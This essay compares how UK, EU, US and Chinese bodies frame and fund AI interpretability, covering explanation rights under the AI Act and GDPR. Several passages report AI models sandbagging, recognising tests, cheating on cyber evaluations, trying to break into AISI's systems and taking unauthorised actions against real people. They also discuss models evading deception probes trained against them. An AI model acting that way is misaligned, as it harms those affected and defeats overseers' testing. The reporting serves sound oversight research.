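Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With today's methods, developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. If the new method works on large models, developers could estimate in advance how likely training is to produce a simple but misaligned solution. That would help to explain why a model turned out as it did, though not what it is computing when it answers a question.

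The third project applies the economics of incentives to AI systems and has little to do with interpretability.

AISI and the government both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, and in March the fund's website still listed it as expected. By August the notice had changed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI had announced no second round on its blog by late October. Researchers who missed the first round therefore have no date to plan for, which matters most to university groups that would have to recruit staff.

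### Speculative risks and company money

A critic could object that AISI is looking for something nobody has seen. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that a check of past test records from many models found no evidence of sandbagging, though some models recognised tests or quietly avoided tasks. The models that sandbagged in the auditing game did so because AISI had trained them to. Meanwhile, lenders and employers use neural networks every day to refuse loans and sort job applications, and few of the people affected can find out why.

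AISI argues in its defence that a government should prepare for the most severe harms before they happen. Its agenda prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread damage, particularly those a government-backed body is best placed to reduce. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it would justify almost any expense if the predicted harm were large enough, so the evidence for the risk matters.

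That evidence became much stronger in 2026. In July, AISI reported that every model in an analysis of its cyber tests had sometimes tried to cheat. One model, given a test that was accidentally impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Later that year, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

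These cases show that models do sometimes act against their developers' intentions. AISI found them by observing the models' behaviour, so they support research on control and alignment more than they support the claim that the worst behaviour will be invisible from outside. The gap between what Opus 4.6 recognised and what it mentioned is better evidence for that claim, but does not prove it.

The critic might also say that the safety label lets AI companies set the agenda. Companies help fund the Alignment Project, and one of its advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The Model Transparency team depends on companies for early access to models. Its leader, Joseph Bloom, has mentioned testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. AISI also studies many questions that the companies need to answer for their own products, such as how to stop a model from detecting that it is being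 tested.

AISI selects the projects itself, and OpenAI has said its contribution does not influence the choice, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI had published its research questions months before OpenAI and Microsoft joined. techUK says the institute concentrates on work that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing.

This is a better answer to the charge of favouritism in awarding grants than to the worry about dependence on developers. AISI concluded from its auditing game that the promising methods need deeper access to models than outside testers often get. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could presumably offer less access next time. A law that guaranteed access would solve this, but choosing different research topics would not, since outsiders can only get a company's best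 model from the company.

### Explainability for the people affected

Other parts of the British government treat understandable AI as a matter of fairness to individuals. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. One of them is "appropriate transparency and explainability". Under this principle, the amount of explanation should depend on the risk and on what is technically possible, and people directly affected by a system should be able to get enough information to enforce their rights. The government chose not to put the principles into law at first.

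In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation. For example, a bank that refused a loan could explain its reasons, who is responsible for the decision, what data it used, how it tried to be fair, how it checked that the system was accurate and reliable, and how the decision might affect the applicant.

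The regulator advises organisations to consider models that people can readily understand, and to use a black box only after thinking carefully about the risks and how they will explain its outputs. This is close to Cynthia Rudin's position. AISI could not follow this advice because it studies the most capable models, which nobody knows how to build in an understandable form.

AISI and the data protection regulator would value different results. AISI would count it as a success if a probe detected a language model hiding its ability, though this would not help the loan applicant. The regulator would want her to receive a letter that correctly explained how her postcode affected the decision, even if the model was so simple that AISI had no reason to study it. The regulator's guidance is not binding, but it is meant to help organisations comply with data protection law, which is binding.

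## Interpretability as a legal duty in the European Union

European Union law treats an explanation as a right. A loan applicant who does not know why software rejected her cannot tell whether it made a mistake, and will struggle to challenge the result. Organisations that use AI also need information to judge its output. An employer that cannot interpret its hiring software's scores has no sound basis for overruling them.

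BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, says companies make decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, jobs and housing with algorithms that consumers cannot see into. The group campaigned for the right to an explanation that is now in the AI Act. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

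Two laws create most of the duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems more like products. Its strictest product duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own loan software is both.

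### What the provider owes the deployer

*Article 13*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems that are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, anything likely to reduce that accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups. The provider of the bank's software, for example, might warn in its instructions that the software makes more errors with applicants who are paid from abroad.

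A provider can learn most of this by running the system on test cases and counting the errors, without knowing what any weight in the network does. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether helping a deployer to interpret the output requires more than this testing.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A probe that estimates the system's uncertainty could be one of these tools. But the tools are only an example, so a provider does not have to supply any if the output is clear enough without them. The deployer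 must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

Overseers must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine. More explanation may not help with this. The neuroradiology study with GPT-4 suggests that a provider could make oversight worse by adding a fluent explanation to its product.

### What the deployer owes the person affected

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a person can ask the deployer of an AI system for a "clear and meaningful" account of what part the system played in a decision about her, and of the decision's main elements. If the deployer is a bank, for example, she has to ask the bank, not the company that made its software.

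Article 86 applies only when a deployer makes a decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a system for running critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already gives her the same right.

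A bank could describe the system's role from its own procedure, for example that staff reject any applicant who scores below 600, without knowing the network's internals. The main elements of the decision may be harder to identify, because a bank that knows only the score cannot say what lowered it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 are much simpler. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest.

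If the bank's website has a chatbot, Article 50 entitles the applicant to know that it is a chatbot, but not how it arrives at its answers. Article 50's duties require no interpretability, but they share the word "transparency" with Article 13, which can make the Act seem to require more understanding of AI than it does.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and to give information to companies that build on them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Act imposes these duties because regulators and downstream companies need a good understanding of models on which so many other systems depend.

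The documentation required by the EU AI Act covers the model's main design choices, what it is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. The last item comes closest to covering the model's internals, but a developer could satisfy it with a general description of the architecture. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce those risks.

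Companies can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may meet the rules another way. For the transparency duties, the code includes a Model Documentation Form, which lets companies easily record the necessary information, according to the Sidley law firm's copy of the Commission's page.

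Interpretability would fit more naturally in the code's chapter on safety and security. Its examples of methods for evaluating a model include benchmarks, adversarial tests, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people to do harm, but no method for examining the model's internals.

The code does make such work easier. Companies that sign it must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations (the numbers in its hidden states) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output), both of which white-box researchers need. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. The code also counts a lack of explainability or transparency as a possible source of systemic risk.

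Signatories must minimise the risk that a model will deceive its testers, for example by sandbagging. The code suggests methods such as prompting the model differently or training it further. This fits the results of AISI's auditing game, where further training worked better than probes. The code also covers a model's written reasoning more than its hidden states. After releasing a model, signatories must let some outside evaluators read its reasoning, if it produces any, but the code does not mention activations at that stage.

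The EU's decision not to require interpretability methods seems sensible, because a regulator would have to specify what a company must find inside its model, and nobody has yet written a test for that. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves companies much room to refuse deeper access. The AI Office's powers may matter more, since it can demand access to a model, while AISI has to negotiate for it.

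### The new dates

Companies were due to meet the high-risk rules from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them in an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. The table combines the law's dates with the rules for older systems in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles.

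| Duty | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026; developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| Disclosure to users (Article 50) | August 2, 2026; providers of content generators that were already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add marks |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | August 2, 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
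| Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) for the uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The delay has made it unclear whether Article 86 applies before December 2027. Lawmakers did not postpone the article itself, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and they did postpone the section of the Act that classifies those systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already names credit scoring and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, because "high-risk" is a legal category and not just a description. But if the applicant is right, the bank owes her an explanation more than a year before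 its supplier has to provide the information the bank may need to write one.

Many existing systems may be exempt for much longer. The rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers explain in the Omnibus that having one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later identical units. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of its loan software in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption also covers deployers, so it seems to remove loan applicants' right to an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

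The exemption rewards suppliers for leaving an opaque product unchanged. But lenders update their credit models, so it may matter less in banking if regulators treat a major update as a change of design.

### Waiting for the standards

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical detail. A provider that follows the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. When the Omnibus passed, the standards and the Commission's guidelines were still in development, according to the law firm Cobalt. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the postponement as partly a way to let companies have the standards before the rules apply. The code of practice for general-purpose models cannot replace the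 standards, because it does not create the same presumption.

How much interpretability the law requires in practice depends largely on what the standards contain. A standard for Article 13 could list the topics that an instruction manual must cover, or it could require a trial in which hiring managers explain what sample scores mean. A provider can cover the listed topics by using a technical writer, but it might have to redesign its product to pass a trial.

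### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR's explanation requirements already apply and do not depend on any standards. The clearest account so far of what companies must explain comes from a small dispute in Austria.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The agency refused to add to what it had already told her, citing trade secrets.

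In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, which did not help her understand her score. She then tried to have the ruling enforced, but the city of Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the agency's explanation appeared to be false as well as vague. The information it had given her showed very good credit standing, but its real assessment had led the operator to refuse her a contract at €10 a month. A court-appointed expert recommended that the agency disclose her data, its mathematical formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also recommended that, to let her check these, the agency disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the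 six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 27, 2025, confirms that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even when the calculation is complicated.

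The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They said that neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce without white-box methods.

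The words "actually applied" are the most important part of the ruling for interpretability because they make faithfulness a legal requirement, whereas it is only good practice under NIST's principles. An inaccurate explanation is therefore unlawful even if it is clear and reassuring.

But CK still could not check an explanation for herself. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law may not generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did. This is a reasonable compromise, since an official with the formula and the data can detect a false explanation more easily than most customers can. It also means that a false explanation may go undetected until somebody complains.

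The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The CJEU narrowed the gap in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the agency even though the phone operator had refused the contract.

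### The refused loan in Vienna

Suppose the bank that uses the neural network is in Vienna and its applicant's debts are in euros. As before, she scored 570 and needed 600. Every €1,000 of debt lowered her score by 6 points, and her postcode lowered it by 60.

If the bank automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 600, the GDPR applies. A letter that mentioned only the applicant's debts could be the type of explanation the CJEU suggested, but it would probably not be enough, because it would leave out the network's use of her postcode. To be safe, the bank should add that she would have got the loan without the postcode penalty, so that she could contest the decision on that ground.

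If the bank claimed that its postcode penalties were a trade secret, it would have to show them to the authority or a court, which would weigh the bank's interest against the applicant's. An official could also check the letter by rerunning her application. NIST's framework does not require a bank to allow this test.

A real network would be harder to explain. The effect of €1,000 of debt might depend on the applicant's income and age, and any one of dozens of changes might have been enough to get her the loan. The ruling does not settle which of these changes the bank must mention, so a bank could choose those that sound most innocent. Even an honest bank would find only the effects it thought to test for. Knowledge of the network's internals could show which inputs deserve a test, but the bank has no duty to acquire it.

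A loan officer might instead make the decision, using the score as one consideration among several. If the officer does not rely heavily on the score, the GDPR right may not apply, and the applicant would turn to Article 86. The applicant could ask what part the score played and what the main reasons for the decision were. The bank might reply that the low score prompted a closer look, and that the officer refused the loan because the applicant's income was irregular. If the officer would have refused anyway, the postcode is arguably not a main element of the decision and the bank could leave it out. If the officer mostly followed the score, it is hard to see how the bank could omit the postcode, which took off twice as many points as the applicant was short.

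Article 86 may matter less for loans than for other decisions. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit already gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender assesses them with automated processing, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't otherwise provide such a right. Job applicants have no equivalent directive, so Article 86 more clearly adds a right for an applicant whose score influenced a human recruiter.

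The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Does Article 13 require explainable models?

Some scholars have argued that Article 13 will force providers of high-risk systems to replace black-box models with ones that people can understand. Others think that adding explanation techniques to a black box could be enough. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues, most of them at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that it relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explanation techniques nor banned black boxes.

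The structure of the article supports the demanding reading. Paragraph 1 covers how providers design and develop a system, while paragraph 2 covers the instructions that come with it. If good instructions were always enough, paragraph 1 would add nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The deployer must also be able to interpret the system's output, which is more than knowing its average accuracy. In the Act's introductory recitals, which are not binding but help courts interpret it, lawmakers wrote that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works.

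Other parts of the text support a less demanding reading. The system has to be only "sufficiently" transparent, with the type and degree of transparency appropriate for the provider and deployer to meet their other obligations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that not every high-risk system must have this ability. Under the more demanding reading, the phrase might exempt only simple systems that need no explanation, but the drafters could have said so.

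The drafting history also supports the weaker reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring providers to use all available state-of-the-art technical means to make their systems' outputs interpretable, but the final Act does not include this requirement.

The text therefore does not require a fully understandable model, but documentation is not always enough. Suppose hiring software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. If the manual gives the error rate and explains that a score of 80 means the applicant resembles people whom past employers rated in the top fifth, an employer can probably interpret the score without knowing how the network calculated it. If the software instead produces a ranking that shifts for reasons nobody can describe, a longer manual will not help. The provider would have to change the product, perhaps by adding an explanation tool, flagging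 uncertain results, or using a simpler model.

On this reading, Article 13 requires providers to design systems whose output deployers can interpret, but it does not require anyone to understand the network. Engineers seem to be preparing for a similar requirement. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for practitioners, presents explainability techniques as one of several practices that can help a provider comply. Whether those techniques produce faithful explanations is a separate problem.

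### Paperwork and understanding

Companies can meet most of these duties by producing documents, even if nobody learns anything from them. A provider can write instructions for use that few deployers read, a model developer can fill in its form, and a bank can send every applicant it rejects the same form letter drafted by its lawyers. If the law rewards companies just for producing an explanation, they will spend their money on compliance staff rather than on finding out how their models behave.

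The Austrian case gives this objection some support. CK received an explanation that appears to have been false, and the enforcement authority considered it adequate. The CJEU ruled more than five years after her first court victory, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published a related but milder criticism, that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

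A company often has to investigate before it can write a truthful document. For example, it has to measure how accurate its hiring software is for older applicants before it can report this, and the measurement may reveal a problem it would otherwise have missed. Other people can also check a written explanation against the facts, as the Vienna court did when it found that the agency's account did not fit them.

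Penalties strengthen the duty to explain for some systems. The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, it can fine those companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. If they ignore its orders, it can add penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a typical bank's credit model. The duty has little effect in countries where no authority is ready to check the explanations, and lawmakers gave the late establishment of these authorities as another reason for postponing the rules.

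The legal duty to explain AI decisions gives companies more reason to learn what a system does than why it does it. A bank could measure the effect of every postcode, disclose it to each applicant and comply fully, yet never learn how its network came to penalise some postcodes. The AI Act does not fund research into that question, which the EU supports separately through grants. The risk of a penalty for a false explanation gives the bank a reason to want better methods, but it could more cheaply replace the network with a simple scorecard whose points anyone can add up. This would give applicants a clear and true explanation without any interpretability research.

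## Interpretability as basic science, and whether the label changes the research

A bank that replaces its neural network with a scorecard solves its own problem, but nobody learns why the network penalised applicants from some postcodes. Science agencies fund research into such questions. They treat interpretability as a general science of neural networks, whose findings could help a convoy officer, a loan applicant or a safety tester. If they are right, it matters little whether funding officials call the work defence, safety or science.

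Many researchers also see interpretability as basic science. In Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the computer scientist David Bau calls the strength of large neural networks "one of the greatest mysteries in science today". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, promises both more assurance about how AI systems behave and insight into the nature of intelligence. Even safety researchers use ordinary science where they can. The alignment team at UK AISI expects to restate many gaps in safety research as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. A specialist could then solve one without taking a view on AI safety.

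The history of electronics supports this view, with a qualification. The physicists who explained how semiconductors conduct electricity did not need to know whether a transistor would be used in a radio or a missile. But much of what they knew about purifying silicon and germanium came from wartime work on radar, so the military had influenced which materials researchers learned to handle first.

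### Governments that fund it as science

In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) told US agencies which research and development to favour in the year beginning October 2026. Russell Vought runs the White House budget office and Michael Kratsios its science office. The memo lists interpretability under fundamental AI research, alongside new model architectures and ways to train models on less data. It has separate lists for applied AI, such as drones and AI for fusion energy, and for methods of evaluating AI. Interpretability is in neither, and it is not among the memo's priorities for military technology.

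The placement is weaker evidence of purpose than it seems. Interpretability shares its entry with "controllability" and "steerability", which operators want, and the stated reason for funding the whole list is American leadership.

More concretely, NSF has paid for a research instrument, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared facility for studying the internals of large models. Bau directs it at Northeastern, and it began in 2024 with a $9 million grant. NDIF addresses the difficulty of working with models of this size. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, among the models NDIF hosts. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, so a university group would need eleven graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to load the model.

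NDIF loads the model once and lets many people share it. A researcher writes a short program that might run the model on a sentence, record the hidden state at one layer, suppress a signal in that state and then finish the run. NDIF runs the program on its own machines and sends back the results. She could use much the same program to study deception, medical errors or grammar, as one would expect if interpretability is a general science.

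NSF officials gave several reasons for the grant. The programme director, Eleni Miltsakaki, called it an "investment in knowledge itself", but also connected it with President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Another official spoke of transparency and accountability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NDIF continued, and it now hosts gpt-oss-20B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. This may only be because NSF had already committed the funding. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a four-year agreement. The money came from NSF's office for research computing, and NSF judged the proposal on intellectual merit and broader impacts, its usual criteria for science.

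Britain treats interpretability as both safety research and basic science. AISI pursues it as safety research, while UKRI, the country's main public research funder, invited proposals in August 2026 for "high-risk fundamental research" on explainable AI in *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The examples range from mechanistic interpretability to post-hoc explanations for different kinds of user. UKRI does not expect a new model or a company within two years, and it counts a failed approach as useful if others can learn from it. Applicants review each other's proposals, about eight per team.

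AISI, by contrast, asked whether anybody could act on the results. A British team with a new kind of probe could reasonably apply to both funders, and would stress the probe's novelty to UKRI and its use against dangerous models to AISI. But UKRI also cares about practical use, even in "fundamental" research. It wants research that could lead to better technology, rejects proposals that are mostly law or social science, and hopes to make Britain an "AI maker rather than AI taker".

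### China's plan for explainable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a major research plan on "explainable and general-purpose next-generation AI methods". Its guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists poor explainability, poor robustness and dependence on large amounts of data as basic scientific problems of deep learning. The foundation wants researchers to work out the principles of deep learning, combine learning with rules in more understandable methods, and apply the results in science. In the same paragraph, it also aims to support China's leading position in international technological competition, much as Washington links basic science to national rivalry.

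Most of the eleven topics for 2026 have little to do with explaining AI. They include quantum physics, the design of fusion reactors, enzymes and other biological parts that survive extreme heat, a model for diagnosing disease from tissue slides, and aircraft engines. The closest is how networks change during training. The winning team would study why models improve predictably with size, what makes them tend to memorise rather than reason, and why training sometimes becomes unstable. It would then have to design a new architecture and show that it outperforms the standard one.

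This is interpretability only in a broad sense. A theory of training could explain how a network came to penalise certain postcodes, but it would not identify the signal that did so in a particular case. The plan was already mixed in 2022, when its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, included the simulation of combustion in engines. China's plan therefore supports the idea that governments see explainability as a scientific problem, but anyone who added up spending on "explainable AI" by programme title would also count a good deal of engine design.

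### The Action Plan and the memo for 2028

Other American documents fit the scientific view less well. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section called "Advance the Science of AI", on finding new approaches that make AI more capable. A separate section after it covers interpretability, control and robustness, and its argument concerns defence. The White House apparently did not consider interpretability part of the science of AI, or at least thought it would be easier to justify on its own.

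One could fairly object that the heading means little. The plan itself calls for "fundamental" advances in interpretability, and two months later the White House placed the subject under fundamental research.

The memo for fiscal year 2028 does not mention interpretability. Kratsios and Vought sort the priorities for basic research by discipline, from physics to biology. AI appears mostly as a tool for other sciences, through the Genesis Mission, a programme to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They say the mission is meant to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". An official could take this as a reason to leave interpretability to the AI companies, but Kratsios and Vought also tell agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do. DARPA describes the problems in AI Forge the same way.

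Omission from a memo of this kind is weak evidence that the government is withdrawing support for interpretability. The memo dropped the previous year's whole list of AI subfields, including adversarial robustness, so the omission was not specific to interpretability. It also covered budget requests for the year starting in October 2027, while AI Forge was preparing to make its first awards with earlier money. In August 2026, a month after the memo, the White House included interpretability in its list of critical technologies. A withdrawal would show up as cancelled awards, an AI Forge round that never opened, or a budget request that left out the programme.

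The memo could even help researchers who call their work basic science, because agencies are supposed to raise and report the share of their budgets that goes to foundational research. The list for mathematics and computer science includes statistics and the measurement of uncertainty, so an NSF official could probably fit a study of how language models represent their own chances of error under that list. She would have to make the case herself, though, whereas a year earlier she could have cited a line in that year's memo.

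Universities may also gain from the thinking behind the memo. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), whose recommendations the memo carries out, makes an argument close to the one for NDIF. It warns that basic AI research will "atrophy" unless academics get access to the computing power and models that companies have.

### What four programmes ask

Headings and budget guidance show how officials describe interpretability. The questions that researchers and companies have to answer are better evidence of whether that description changes the research. The table compares these questions for DARPA's 2016 XAI call, AI Forge, AISI's Alignment Project and Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to let the organisations using those systems interpret the output.

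| | Who must understand | Which part of the system | When | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI call | The person relying on the system, such as an analyst | Individual decisions, and the system's general strengths and weaknesses | During a task | People perform better than they do with an ordinary system |
| AI Forge | Operators, auditors and certifying officials | Internal mechanisms, outward behaviour and whole agents | Before use, during a mission and after a failure | Causal claims that pass tests, and results on mission-like benchmarks |
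| Alignment Project | Researchers who test or monitor models | Mainly hidden states, especially signs of deception | Mostly before release, with future models in mind | Reasons to expect a method to work on more capable models |
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | The output | When the system goes on sale and throughout its use | A "sufficiently transparent" system; the Act prescribes no experiment |

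The intended reader of an explanation strongly affects what researchers build. An analyst has minutes and may know nothing about neural networks, while an AISI researcher can spend weeks on one model. The XAI call ruled out some science for this reason. It said research on how people model each other's minds might help in designing explanations, but it excluded funding for such research for its own sake. AISI suggests studying chess moves that no human would find, as practice for understanding superhuman systems. Such a study would have been hard to fund under XAI unless it also helped a user.

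The programmes overlap most in which parts of a system they want people to examine. The 2016 XAI call already mentioned techniques for linking concepts to individual nodes in a network. DARPA and AISI now both want researchers to change a model's internals and observe the effects. Article 13 is the exception, since a supplier can satisfy it without examining the network's internals if the output is clear enough.

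AISI and DARPA classify some of the same techniques differently. AISI treats steering a model's hidden states as interpretability, while DARPA lists it under AI control, as a way to correct an agent in the middle of a mission. The same split applies to research on models that recognise when they are being tested. The classification affects which projects compete with each other. AI Forge allows each university only one proposal per round, so a steering project there competes with sandboxes for agents, whereas at AISI it was grouped with lie detectors.

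Timing affects which methods are worth developing. A causal analysis that takes an hour per answer is too slow for a convoy officer, but a researcher testing a model before release can run it overnight. AISI worries that a method will stop working on future models. Researchers usually work out what an internal feature stands for by highlighting the words that activate it. A future model might do most of its reasoning in hidden states, without producing words, which would leave little to highlight.

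The four differ most in the evidence they would require. Suppose a team has a probe that seems to detect when a model is deceiving someone. Under XAI, the team would probably give the probe's warnings to half of a group of analysts and test whether they made better decisions than the other half. For AI Forge, the team would suppress the signal in something like the convoy planner and check whether its behaviour changed as predicted. AISI would want to know what happens when developers train a model against the probe, on purpose or by accident, since the model might learn to deceive without setting it off. A company complying with Article 13 would need none of these experiments, but if it included a warning, it would have to make sure that an employer understood it.

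All the research teams could start with the same probe and much the same code, but their next experiments would differ, and a probe could pass one and fail another. For example, a signal that helps analysts today may disappear once a developer trains a model against it. So the scientific view seems right about the tools but too optimistic about the evidence, because a result produced for one purpose does not necessarily answer the question that matters for another.

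The label also affects how much time and access researchers get. AI Forge projects last 12 months, UKRI's last up to two years, China's last three, and NDIF's award lasts four. The White House now recommends grants of five years or more for its most ambitious research, which would suit work on a theory of how networks learn much better than AI Forge's 12 months. NDIF has more time than an AI Forge project, but it hosts only models whose weights are public. To look inside a leading company's model, a researcher needs the company's permission, which AI Forge may help her get.

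### One line of work, several funders

Bau's work on individual neurons in an image network is a useful check on whether the label changes the research, because very different funders have paid for his work and for the research that grew out of it.

In *Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bau and colleagues asked what each unit in a network responds to. They used images in which people had marked objects such as lamps and trees pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the area A where it was most active and compared it with the area B that people had marked for a concept:

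IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is the area where the unit's activation and the object overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a lamp covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The researchers added up the areas over all the images and called the unit a lamp detector if the score was above 0.04. That threshold is low, but a unit that responded at random would rarely reach it for a small object.

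The paper's acknowledgements list NSF, several companies and the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, through which the US defence department funds basic research. Kratsios and Vought cite the same fellowship as a model for long grants. Defence and science funding therefore both supported the experiment from the start, and the defence funding was also labelled basic science.

A unit that responds to snow may still have no influence on a network's output. Bau and colleagues tested for such influence in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by switching units off in a scene classifier. When they switched off the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, in a layer of 512, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy across all types of scene hardly changed.

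This paper's acknowledgements list DARPA's XAI programme as well as NSF. The XAI call was about explanations for end users, but the paper's main results concern what happens inside the network, and the ski-resort experiment needed no users. The XAI label evidently did not stop DARPA from funding a study that NSF, a science agency, also funded.

By 2022 the research had moved to language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how a model recalls facts. They gave the model a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, scrambled its internal representation of the name so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. As with the ski resorts, they changed something inside the model and checked whether the output changed too. The paper had both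 defence and AI safety funding. Its acknowledgements again list DARPA's explainable AI programme, XAI, along with a second DARPA programme, SAIL-ON, Israeli research funders, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a private funder.

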